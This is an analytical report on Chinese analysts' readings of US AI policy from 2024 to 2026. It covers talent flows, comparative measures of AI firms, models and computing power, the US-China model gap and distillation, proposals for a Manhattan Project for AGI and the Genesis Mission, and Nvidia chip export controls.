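On talent, Li and Fan cite the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which found that skilled immigrants helped found nearly 60 percent of leading American AI companies. They also cite Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who said that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. Many Americans were therefore urging the government to keep more foreign graduates and relax its checks on Chinese citizens.

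Li and Fan expected mainstream opinions of this kind to gradually become policy. Those on electricity and AI education did, but on immigration Trump did the opposite. *China in Transition*, from the Japanese government research institute RIETI, describes shorter visas and more rejections for graduate students and researchers in technical fields, and a new $100,000 fee to apply for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers.

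Xu and Wang build much of their case on damage the United States has done to itself. In February 2025 the Trump administration laid off 170 people at the National Science Foundation, including AI experts. It also delayed medical research funding and froze about $2.2 billion in federal grants to Harvard. Xu and Wang expect American basic research to stall and Chinese scientists to return to China, which already produces four times as many graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as the United States.

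Xu and Wang also argue from the history of the internet, in which Chinese companies first copied American websites, then adapted them to Chinese users, and finally made products that Americans had to copy, TikTok above all. They think the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 showed that Chinese AI had reached the second stage. Unlike TikTok's developers, however, AI developers need hardware that Washington can refuse to sell them, which weakens the analogy. Xu and Wang mention the chip restrictions only near the end, as something that makes China's internal challenges worse, and do not consider whether the restrictions could stop Chinese AI from following the same path.

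American researchers accept part of the argument about talent. Andrew Lohn, who leads a team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a congressional commission in April 2026 that China's recruitment drive had benefited from American policies that repelled foreigners. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) cites a 2022 study for this, which is too old to show the effect of Trump's cuts. Lohn adds that the United States has a good record of keeping the foreigners it admits. Lu and Cai write that some researchers who would have gone to America or Europe now choose Asia, Latin America or the Middle East, but their figures on foreign researchers come from a tracker published in March 2024. The United States seems to be losing researchers, but none of these authors counts how many have left, and the loss may take years to affect the quality of American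 models.

Han Liqun, another CICIR researcher, looks for weakness in American politics. Han argued in August 2025 that technology and capital interests were moving from lobbying Washington to reshaping it, which would keep straining the structure of political power there. Han is pessimistic about American power generally, and suggested in October 2025 that the dollar's dominance might soon reach a turning point. Li and Fan, at the same institute, had earlier treated the technology companies as an asset, calling them part of the vanguard of American expansion abroad and pointing to the executives who went with Trump to the Middle East in spring 2025.

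Both could be right, since companies can win markets abroad while distorting politics at home. But the Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggest that Washington could still overrule a leading AI company.

### What CAICT counts

CAICT's annual report on the AI industry, published in January 2026, measures models, companies, money and machines, and says little about what the United States is trying to do. The policy section's only paragraph on the United States covers Trump's January 2025 order and a law against sexual deepfakes, but omits the AI Action Plan. Elsewhere CAICT remarks that Washington uses chip controls to protect a generational advantage, but it does not develop the point or argue, as Lu and Cai do, that Washington wants to make the gap permanent.

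The press article *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says* (Tong, 2026) gives some of CAICT's figures, including counts of companies and estimates of market share. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counts important new models, and *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* (Data Party THU) reported the results to Chinese readers.

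| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies, September 2025 | 13,725 | 6,003 | Tong, from CAICT |
| Share of the world AI market | 18.5% | 10.6% | Tong, from CAICT |
| Investment in AI companies, first half of 2025 | $38.1 billion | $3.67 billion | CAICT |
| "Landmark" models released in 2025 | 50 | 31 | Data Party THU, from Stanford |

The American lead is less than two to one on some of these measures and more than ten to one on another, so how strong the American position looks depends largely on the measure.

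The number of AI companies depends on how they are defined. For September 2025, CAICT counted 6,003 Chinese firms, while CCID (2026), another research body under the industry ministry, used the ministry's figure of more than 5,300. CAICT was then leading work on two industry standards, one defining the AI sector and the other setting out how to identify an AI company. By June 2026 its count had passed 6,600, or 15 percent of the world total, according to China Daily (2026), which implies about 44,000 companies worldwide. If CAICT's method did not change, the number of Chinese firms grew by a tenth in nine months while China's share of the total fell slightly.

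The number of models depends even more on what is counted. *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (China Daily, 2025) takes its figure from the organizers of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, who announced in July 2025 that China had released 1,509 of the world's 3,755 large models, more than any other country. Stanford counts only high-impact models and puts the United States well ahead. The Shanghai figure reflects how many Chinese organizations have built a model, but it is a poor guide to how good the models are, so Stanford's count is better for judging who leads.

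The gap is widest in investment. CAICT acknowledges that Chinese investment is an order of magnitude smaller. *Report affirms China's AI rise* (Cheng, 2026) cites a larger estimate from Stanford, a 23-fold American advantage. Cheng thinks this reflects well on China, which is catching up despite the gap. But the gap could also make it harder for China to stay close as models become more expensive to train.

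Computing power is the hardest to compare. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) put China's total in 2024 at 280 EFLOPS (280 billion billion calculations a second) and called this among the highest in the world. The agency counts calculations on 32-bit numbers, but much AI work uses shorter numbers that the same chips process several times faster. A national total also doesn't measure how many of the machines can work together on one large model.

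CAICT's annual report describes individual sites. It lists 230,000 Nvidia chips at xAI's first Colossus cluster, 550,000 planned for the first phase of Colossus 2, and a 10-gigawatt OpenAI project that CAICT equates to four or five million chips. It also names three countries outside the United States that are planning gigawatt-scale clusters (the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India), but it mentions no Chinese project of that size. Its Chinese examples are "supernodes", such as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which link hundreds of chips closely enough to work as one machine.

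CAICT also tested Chinese chips running DeepSeek's R1 and found that some were about as accurate as a system built on Nvidia's H800. Accuracy is easier to match than speed and cost, which also matter to buyers. Lu and Cai write that Huawei and Cambricon chips are gradually narrowing the gap with Nvidia, but offer no measurements. Lohn, writing from Washington, thinks Beijing is promoting domestic chips even if that causes shortages in the near term. Lohn also says Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted American chips, which makes any count of Chinese computing power uncertain.

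The American advantage therefore seems much larger in computing power than in models. Li and Fan write surprisingly little about the size of the computing advantage, as do Lu and Cai, so both articles make the American position look weaker than it is.

In October 2025, ByteDance's cloud service, Volcano Engine, was processing 30 trillion tokens a day, compared with 42 trillion at Google. By that measure, Chinese people and companies use AI on nearly the American scale, despite the difference in investment.

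### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Xu and Wang write that the best American model was 9.3 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in 2024 and 1.7 percent ahead by February 2025. These numbers match figures in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which come from a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A 1.7 percent lead means that voters preferred the American model's answers only a little more than half of the time. It does not mean that the Chinese model was 98.3 percent as capable, because the rating scale is arbitrary. Many of the questions people ask on such a site are also easy enough for both models to answer well.

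Using CAICT's own test suite, 方升 (Fangsheng), its researchers found that by December 2025 leading Chinese models were about level with foreign ones in basic abilities but clearly behind in reasoning. They call the reasoning shortfall one of the main causes of the overall gap. The finding is especially useful, partly because CAICT answers to the ministry that promotes the industry and had no incentive to exaggerate the shortfall. CAICT also acknowledges that older tests of general knowledge and school mathematics no longer reach the limits of what models can do. Some of the apparent equality in basic abilities may therefore only reflect tests that have become too easy.

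Chinese outlets reported Stanford's 2026 index in contradictory ways. Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported that the gap between the best models had largely closed. Data Party THU, a Chinese data science outlet, listed "widening US-China gaps" among the index's findings. The Fudan University center published its own reading, *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), three days after the index came out, and Lu and Cai had cited the previous edition. Because Chinese analysts rely heavily on this one American source, their agreement that the gap is closing is weaker evidence than it seems.

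Lohn says Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones. This roughly fits the view of CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, that Chinese firms often catch up on key techniques within one or two generations of models. It also explains how Caixin can be right about near-parity and CAICT about a gap in reasoning, since a model six months behind may do almost as well on ordinary questions and much worse on the hardest ones.

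Later evidence fits this estimate. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, first and second in the world. Both are closed, meaning customers can use them but not download them.

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Lohn told the commission that American companies once led there too but had lost that lead. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the same commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, the largest such family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. By CAICT's count, 60 percent of newly adapted models in August 2025 were based on a Chinese open model, up from 10 percent in February 2024. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo as an American alternative in December 2026, but China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two coding tests, according to the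 newsletter The Rundown AI.

Lu and Cai, and Xu and Wang, foresaw this in 2025, and it is probably their best prediction. They were less careful in explaining how the Chinese companies had caught up. Lu and Cai credit clever engineering under a shortage of computing power, and their main evidence is that DeepSeek needed much less of it to train R1 than OpenAI needed for GPT-4. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, almost two years before R1, and in the meantime the computing power needed to train a comparable model had fallen for everyone.

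They also leave out distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of copying their models this way. Reuters reported in November 2026 that, according to an American official, Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap is narrowing, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Washington is right, Chinese companies can stay close behind American ones for as long as they have access to American models, but will find it hard to overtake them. Xu and Wang's third stage, in which China leads and Americans copy, would then be further off than the history of TikTok suggests.

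Public rankings can also miss the strongest American systems. When Lohn testified, Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public, and Lohn said China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. Unless Chinese laboratories are holding back equally strong models, the published scores understate the American lead.

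## How do they read proposals for a Manhattan Project for AGI?

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his administration also compared to the Manhattan Project. Chinese analysts have responded mainly to the Genesis Mission. They disagree about whether the comparison makes sense, and Lu Chuanying of Tongji University argues that China and the United States are taking different paths to AGI.

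### What the Americans proposed

All 12 commissioners approved USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Their first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also give the goods these companies need a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defense procurement, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others.

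The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every kind of thinking, and added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Matching people and surpassing the best of them are different goals, so it is unclear what would count as success for the program.

According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) for years before Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a wider public.

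The USCC's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) cites a 2017 government plan to make China a leader in AI by 2030, an estimate of more than $150 billion in state-led semiconductor investment since 2014, and about 50 Chinese companies developing AI models, all without mentioning AGI. Much of what it describes is Chinese weakness. Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, thought Chinese firms trailed American ones in AI by at least two years. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the chapter contains no evidence for that.

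Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea to the others, gave a different reason in an interview with Axios (2025). He had told them to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. The success of DeepSeek in January 2025 seemed to support this. But his argument rests on what Washington might not know, so it doesn't depend on evidence about China and couldn't be refuted by it.

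Better evidence appeared that same month in the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from a Washington group founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The group named two Chinese research institutes with "the open ambition to achieve AGI", the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). It complained that the United States, by contrast, had no explicitly named national AGI program.

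They wanted several "moonshots" at once, arguing that AGI depends on more than hardware and that the government could therefore afford more than one attempt. One would be a large computing cluster on a military base near Washington, with a general in charge. They also wanted the National Security Council to prepare ways to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that other countries might use as weapons against the United States.

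*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published in March 2025, is a well-known argument against such projects. It proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety explained the reasoning in the *Superintelligence Strategy* issue of its AI Safety Newsletter. A country that builds superintelligence can threaten its rivals if it keeps control of it, and endangers everyone if it doesn't. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they will probably threaten to sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks, and the threat alone may be enough to stop it. Outlook Business quoted Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as saying that a Manhattan Project "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide".

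This argument is a deduction from nuclear strategy, and how well it applies to China depends on whether leaders in Beijing believe superintelligence is possible and fairly near. It is also closer to the January memo than it looks, since Schmidt's group had already asked for plans to attack other countries' systems.

### The Genesis Mission

Published Chinese reactions to the Commission's proposal are hard to find. What the same analysts later wrote about other programs is a poor guide to their views on it, because the Genesis Mission, for example, has a different purpose.

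Trump signed the order for the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. Li Yan of CICIR explained in *America's Genesis Mission* (2025) that the plan is to combine the government's scientific data, the national laboratories' supercomputers and automated experimental facilities in a single platform. Technology companies would help run a continuous, AI-centered research loop on problems such as nuclear fusion, new medicines, critical materials and semiconductors. The mission is mainly a way to use AI in science, whereas the Commission had wanted the government to get AGI built.

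*National Mobilization for the AI Era*, by Xin, Yao and colleagues at Fudan University (2026), called the order a "nationwide mobilization" comparable to the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project because of the intensity of the policy and the scale of the organization. It argued that Washington was trying to use national power to bring data, computing power, talent and institutions together in one research system, and that the effort showed how urgent the competition had become for the Americans. Wang Yibo, a co-author, also wrote with Cai Cuihong about the "power logic" of Trump's AI policy, and both works treat a technology program primarily as an exercise of state power.

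Li rejects the comparison between developing AGI and the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project was a secret wartime program with one aim, to build a weapon before Nazi Germany did, and its scientists had to solve specific problems in physics and engineering. Progress in AI comes from constant small improvements in data, algorithms and computing power, and its value lies in use across the whole economy. Technology, people and money also move between countries much more freely than in the 1940s, so Li thinks no country can keep AI to itself. Li also thinks people who favor a central government platform underestimate how decentralized innovation is. Li calls the comparison a political rallying point that may hide the real difficulties.

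Li lists three difficulties with the program. It needs steady money for many years, but Trump has cut federal research and will leave office. It needs a lot of electricity from an old, strained grid, even though one of its aims is to solve energy problems. It also needs government agencies, universities and competing companies to share data and intellectual property that they would normally guard.

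The point about money seems the most serious. A president can reorganize agencies by order, but only Congress can appropriate funds, and the administration had already proposed deep cuts to the National Science Foundation. The Fudan team measured the Mission by its ambition and organization, but a comparison with the Manhattan Project should also include spending.

Li's broader argument has gaps. Li says that technology now moves freely, but describes an American embargo on chips in the same article. Li also says that the order names no country, then that it acknowledges American science is behind China's, so the acknowledgment must be Li's interpretation. More importantly, Li assumes that AI has no single breakthrough comparable to the bomb, but does not explain why people who want a Manhattan Project for AGI are wrong to believe that AGI is one. Li could correctly answer that the Genesis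 Mission isn't an AGI project, but that makes the article a weak guide to what CICIR thinks of the Commission's proposal.

The difference may be partly due to the intended readers. Li wrote in English for China-US Focus, where persuading Americans that crash programs fail does China no harm. The Fudan team published first in Chinese on WeChat, where describing American urgency helps make the case for Chinese effort. This is only a possibility, since the comparison uses one article from each of two institutes.

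### Lu Chuanying's two roads to AGI

Lu's June 2026 chapter in 肖 and colleagues is the fullest Chinese treatment of AGI as a matter for governments. Lu begins with an argument among AI researchers. Some, mostly scientists, think AGI requires a better understanding of intelligence, including how minds form concepts and learn. Others, mostly in industry, expect to approach it by making today's models larger and giving them more computing power and data. Lu's example is the disagreement between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether large models can lead to AGI.

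Lu thinks both camps wrongly assume that technology and commercial incentives will produce AGI, while governments only support or regulate it. That arrangement might work for narrow AI, but nobody knows which technical approach will lead to AGI, when it will arrive or what it will do to society. Companies left to themselves may all put too many resources into the same approach, and they can't deal with the social risks and political pressure that follow.

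AGI is therefore a strategic problem for states. It is in some ways a public good, and the research needs risky, long-term investment and coordination of computing power, data, people, capital and rules. Lu wants governments to create conditions in which companies and scientists can keep exploring, the public accepts their work, and the risks stay under control. He does not want governments to choose the technology.

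Lu then compares how the two countries do this. The United States follows a "model-centered road" (模型中心道路). It treats AGI as the ultimate goal of innovation, concentrates resources on making models more capable, and expects its technical lead to set the world's standards. The government does the planning, funds basic research and supervises safety, while a few large companies do most of the technical work. This road may produce breakthroughs quickly, but the companies may lock themselves into one technical approach and have little room to change course if it stops working. The concentration of computing power and data also worsens disputes over ethics and security.

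China follows a "general infrastructure road" (通用基础设施道路), which treats AGI as a basic capability for the state to build into national development rather than a finish line. The government links computing centers, organizes data and opens industries and public services to AI, so that AI capability spreads and accumulates across the economy and several technical approaches can survive. Lu considers this road more stable and easier to control, but expects coordination costs to rise and cannot say how fast breakthroughs will come.

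Lu concludes that neither approach is simply better, and that each country has made a rational choice given its institutions, stage of development and goals. Lu also warns against reducing the difference to state control versus the market, since both governments are trying to sustain a long and uncertain search.

Lu argues persuasively that markets alone may handle AGI badly, and the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models are a good example of the political pressure Lu has in mind. Lu's description of the American approach to AGI is less reliable. Lu traces systematic American planning for AGI to a report that the Obama White House published in 2016, but that report agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away. As late as January 2025, Schmidt's group was complaining that Washington had no national program for AGI. Lu seems to be attributing the ambitions of OpenAI,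 Google and Anthropic to the government.

Americans have made the same mistake about China. Schmidt's group thought the Chinese system was better organized to pursue AGI, while Lu sees a deliberate plan on the American side. Each looked at the other country's orders, institutes and investments and saw a more coherent AGI program than people inside that country did.

The Genesis Mission also fits poorly into Lu's scheme. Lu counts it as part of the model-centered road because it puts the most advanced models to work in government research. But it joins up the government's data and computers and opens its laboratories to AI in energy, materials and medicine, which is much of what Lu describes as the Chinese road.

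Lu leaves out another reason for the difference. American companies can bet on ever larger models because they have the chips, and Chinese companies have far fewer. Spreading AI through the economy may be wise, but it is also the option open to China when it cannot buy enough of the best hardware.

Finally, the risks are less balanced than Lu suggests. The American road may fail or do harm, while Lu says only that the Chinese road may be expensive and slow. Slowness matters little if AGI is far away or if coming second does little harm, but it could matter more than everything else in the comparison if AGI is near and the first country to build it gains a lasting advantage. The Commission's whole case depends on that possibility, which Lu does not discuss.

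### Is China trying to build AGI?

Lu remarked, fairly cautiously, that China's strategy documents do not name AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke went further in The Wire China in 2025, writing that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They argued that most influential policy advisers in China did not expect AGI soon and saw today's methods as a promising step that probably would not be enough. They also wrote that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target and that there was no sign of a large, Manhattan Project-style investment. In their view, American companies were racing one another to AGI and using China as a justification.

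Other Chinese writing from that year supports them. In Yang's *ASI* (2025), scholars from Fudan and other Chinese universities urged people to treat superintelligence as a real and approaching problem, and acknowledged that theirs was still a minority view. A pull quote from China Youth Daily in Zhu (2025) puts Lu's contrast more bluntly: America uses its strong capital markets to gamble on AGI, while China looks for opportunities in value for money and industrial use.

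*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, argues the opposite. Its best evidence comes from below the national level. The city of Beijing helped set up BIGAI in 2020, with support from the ministries of science and education. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision expert who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, founded the institute to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is AGI in the strong sense. In 2023 the city published measures that called for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including brain-inspired systems and AI that learns through a robot body. Shanghai followed in April 2025 with a program covering five subfields of AGI.

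Jamestown's case is weaker at the national level, largely because 通用, the first word in the Chinese term for AGI (通用人工智能), can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". In June 2025, the industry ministry told its officials to coordinate "general large models" and industry-specific ones. Jamestown took this as a sign that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy, but the ministry was distinguishing models that can do many jobs from models built for one industry. ChatGPT is already general in that sense. A 2023 contest in Inner Mongolia, which drew more than 120 companies, also had "general artificial intelligence" in its name. Its organizers paired it with a new center for bringing AI into industry, so they were probably not asking for machines that match human minds.

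Jamestown also relies on two speeches Xi Jinping gave to the Politburo, though it doesn't quote him using the term AGI in either. In 2018 he told members to venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI, and in April 2025 he told them to seize the initiative. Jamestown reads the first speech as presupposing AGI and the second as tacitly endorsing it, but a leader who wanted better chatbots and factory software could have said the same things.

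More direct evidence shows that Lu's statement is too strong. The leadership's own documents use the term, though not as a dated national goal. The State Council's 2017 plan, which Lu treats as the foundation of Chinese AI strategy, lists "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among its research topics. Jamestown quotes this phrase but then says, oddly, that policy in those years stopped short of using the term. On 28 April 2023, according to the official account of a meeting about the economy, the Politburo called for attention to developing 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence) and to preventing the risks. It may have meant large language models, since ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier.

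Chinese companies are much more open about pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Jamestown treats remarks like this as a sign of what the Party wants. But Wu was also promoting Alibaba's plan to make its Qwen models a kind of Android for AI, and Chinese executives selling AI have the same reasons to predict AGI as American ones. Still, his remarks show that leading Chinese developers are not content with industrial applications.

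The most useful correction to both sides comes from CSET, the Georgetown University center where Andrew Lohn works. Schmidt and Jack Shanahan had written op-eds praising China for spreading AI through society while America fixated on AGI. CSET's researchers replied that China pursues AGI as well as spreading AI. The state backs large models like DeepSeek's, brain-inspired AI, systems that connect computers to human brains, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely to produce an early form of AGI, because it gives a system endless data and lets it test itself against reality.

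If they are right, putting AI into factories and cities is a way of working toward AGI, and Lu's contrast between applying AI and pursuing AGI partly disappears. CSET confirms Lu's claim that China's path leaves more room for different technical approaches. But its findings also mean that China's focus on applications does not show a lack of interest in AGI.

This evidence suggests that China wants AGI and supports research aimed at it, but is not running a crash program to reach it first. A secret program is possible, but an American-style one would be hard to hide because it would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in one place, and CAICT's survey lists no Chinese site on that scale. A secret program based on embodied or brain-inspired AI might need less hardware and would be harder to detect.

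In later research for the Commission, Luong raised a different worry. Open models need less computing power to deploy, so Chinese factories can adopt them widely and produce data that their competitors don't have. Luong concluded that China might gain an advantage this way even if controls on computing power for training succeed. A Manhattan Project for AGI would do little about that, unless AGI came soon enough to make the data unimportant.

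### Would an American project start the race?

Hendrycks and colleagues expected rivals to sabotage an American project. Beijing could also respond with its own crash program, in which case the Commission would have helped cause the race that Helberg described.

The Commission's chapter contains some support for this. Google's AlphaGo beat China's best Go player in May 2017, which Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment", and the State Council published its national AI plan two months later. Officials must have begun drafting the plan before the match, so the defeat probably made it more urgent rather than causing it. The Commission also found that American export controls had pushed China to spend more on its chip industry and develop it faster.

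Qi Haotian of Peking University describes the same mechanism in the military chapter for 肖 and colleagues. Qi writes that each side tends to see the other's new military AI as pressure and responds by investing as much or more, so both may win the race but lose their security. In an ordinary security dilemma, two countries that only want to be safe alarm each other by accident. Qi considers this situation worse because both China and the United States want to change the balance in their own favor. If Qi is right, American reassurance would help only up to a point.

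Qi also gives a reason why a weaker power might act early. AI could help a strong country find and destroy its rival's nuclear forces, and a rival that doubted its weapons would survive might feel it had to use them before losing them. Qi writes about military AI in general and does not mention the American proposals, but this fear is similar to the one that Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to the rivals of a country building superintelligence.

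So far the Genesis Mission has not set off a visible Chinese race to AGI. Six months after Trump signed the order, he and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold government talks on AI, and Lu was still describing a Chinese approach that does not stake everything on the most advanced models. But the Genesis Mission is only a mild test of how China would react, since it is a science program and Li, for one, doubted that it would work. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a program that Congress had funded and openly called a race to AGI.

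The original Manhattan Project is also a discouraging precedent, because it gave the United States a monopoly on the bomb for only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. China tested its first bomb in 1964 under a national program called Project 596, which the Commission mentions in the same chapter as an early example of Chinese techno-nationalism.

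## How do they read chip controls and the export of the full American AI stack?

On 13 May 2025, two days before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. By 15 May, researchers at CICIR's institute for technology and cyber security studies had argued on WeChat that the repeal would not ease pressure on China (CICIR, 2025). They wrote that Washington would sell more American AI to the rest of the world, press harder on Chinese AI and tighten its export controls on China.

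### Widen the source, cut the flow

CICIR calls the two halves of this policy 开源 and 截流, "widen the source" and "cut the flow". The phrase plays on 开源节流, an old saying that means "earn more and spend less". CICIR replaced 节, "economize", with 截, which sounds the same and means "intercept". Washington widens the source by spreading American AI around the world, and cuts the flow by keeping Chinese AI from spreading. CICIR says the goal is a global AI ecosystem without China. The English translation in Bill Bishop's newsletter Sinocism renders 开源 as "open source", its usual meaning in computing, so English readers could mistake the piece for a comment on open-source software.

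The Biden administration wanted to control where advanced chips went worldwide. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export controls, described a three-tier licensing system for high-end chips and some AI models. According to *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, the amount of computing power a country could buy would have depended on its willingness to keep chips from reaching China.

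According to CICIR, the Trump administration and technology companies, led by Nvidia, were extremely unhappy with the rule. They accepted that it might keep some technology from China, but thought it would burden American firms, strain alliances and push some countries toward the Chinese camp. CICIR relies on months of Reuters and Bloomberg stories to trace the debate in Washington, from talk of amending the rule to talk of abolishing it, though the institute may also have information from its parent ministry.

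Repealing the AI Diffusion Rule loosened controls on chip exports, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued three guidance documents the same day that tightened them (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). One covered chips used to train AI models, another gave industry advice on preventing chip diversion, and the third applied General Prohibition 10 to advanced Chinese chips. CICIR says that all three nominally concerned AI chips overseas but were really aimed at containing China.

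CICIR discusses the third measure first. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from dealing in an item they know, or have reason to know, was involved in a breach of American export controls. The Decoder's *U.S. is cracking down on Huawei's AI hardware* explained that BIS considered Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips to depend on American technology, or on equipment made with American software. If Huawei had obtained the chips without the necessary license, a company in a third country might break American law just by using one.

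CICIR described the measure in its strongest form, saying that any use of Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates American export controls. The Decoder called such use a potential violation, and BIS replaced its press release on 16 May, the day after CICIR published its commentary.

But CICIR was right that the measure mattered. Foreign Minister Wang Yi called it an attempt at "a complete blockade on China's chips" (Bishop 2025, *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"*). The China Academy (2025), a Chinese commentary site, conceded that it looked like guidance without enforcement power but judged it the most direct restriction yet on Chinese-made AI chips. China Daily complained in *US should cease measures aimed at curbing China's high-tech progress* (2025) that Washington was trying to stop other countries from dealing with China in AI chips.

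American observers disagreed about what the repeal meant. Kharon read the new documents much as CICIR did, as aimed more narrowly at China. FDD thought the administration had dropped a system for keeping chips out of Chinese hands without proposing a clear alternative. Both have a point, because Washington kept its rules about China but gave up a way of supervising other countries' purchases, and the rules are hard to enforce without that supervision.

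CCID, the industry ministry's other research body, reacted more slowly. On 19 May, six days after Washington announced that it was abolishing the Diffusion Rule, CCID issued a Chinese translation of the rule to help government departments. The translators' introduction does not mention the abolition.

### Did the controls only tighten?

CICIR forecast that the intensity of export controls on China would "only increase, not decrease" (只增不减) in Trump's second term. In May 2025 that looked likely to prove right, because in April Washington had started requiring licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits, and Nvidia had taken a $5.5 billion charge.

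Within two months the administration had reversed its block on the H20. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defended the decision at CSIS, saying the United States was "not necessarily cutting everything off from China", Kharon reported. He worried about large computing runs to train sophisticated models, and much less about small-scale use of AI to run a Chinese app.

In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* describes the H200 as a lot more capable than the H20. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for such chips and began to consider each application. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) gives the main conditions:

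- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the company shipped to American customers.
- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American buyers.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- A third party in the United States had to test the chips.
- Washington charged a 25 percent tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China.

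CICIR had ruled out a loosening of chip controls, but allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China clearly loosened them. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026 that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to approve the sales faster.

Most of the chips still did not arrive, largely because Beijing held them back. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. The firms reportedly pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which was encouraging them to use domestic chips and feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite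 approvals*). In August Beijing began to admit some case by case, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. CICIR had assumed in its forecast that Washington would decide how many American chips China got, but for much of 2026 Beijing made that decision.

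Yao Xu and Li Chenyao, of Cai Cuihong's center at Fudan, explain the American side better in *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (March 2026). They argue that a complete cutoff would push Chinese companies to replace American chips faster, while selling them limited numbers of slower chips could keep them behind and would cost Washington less. BIS considered only chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

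American officials partly confirm this reading. Kessler said in January that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". But Yao and Li also report that Washington was divided over the policy. Some members of Congress wanted American customers to be served first and Congress to vote on some chip exports. Researchers at two American think tanks warned that the sales would add to China's computing power, and one of them thought BIS could not verify where the chips ended up. The policy emerged from this dispute, and Trump announced it after meeting Xi, so it was probably less calculated than Yao and Li suggest. In the Guancha.cn interview, Cai Cuihong says that Trump's second term allows more executive discretion and deal-making than Biden's rules did, which fits the record well.

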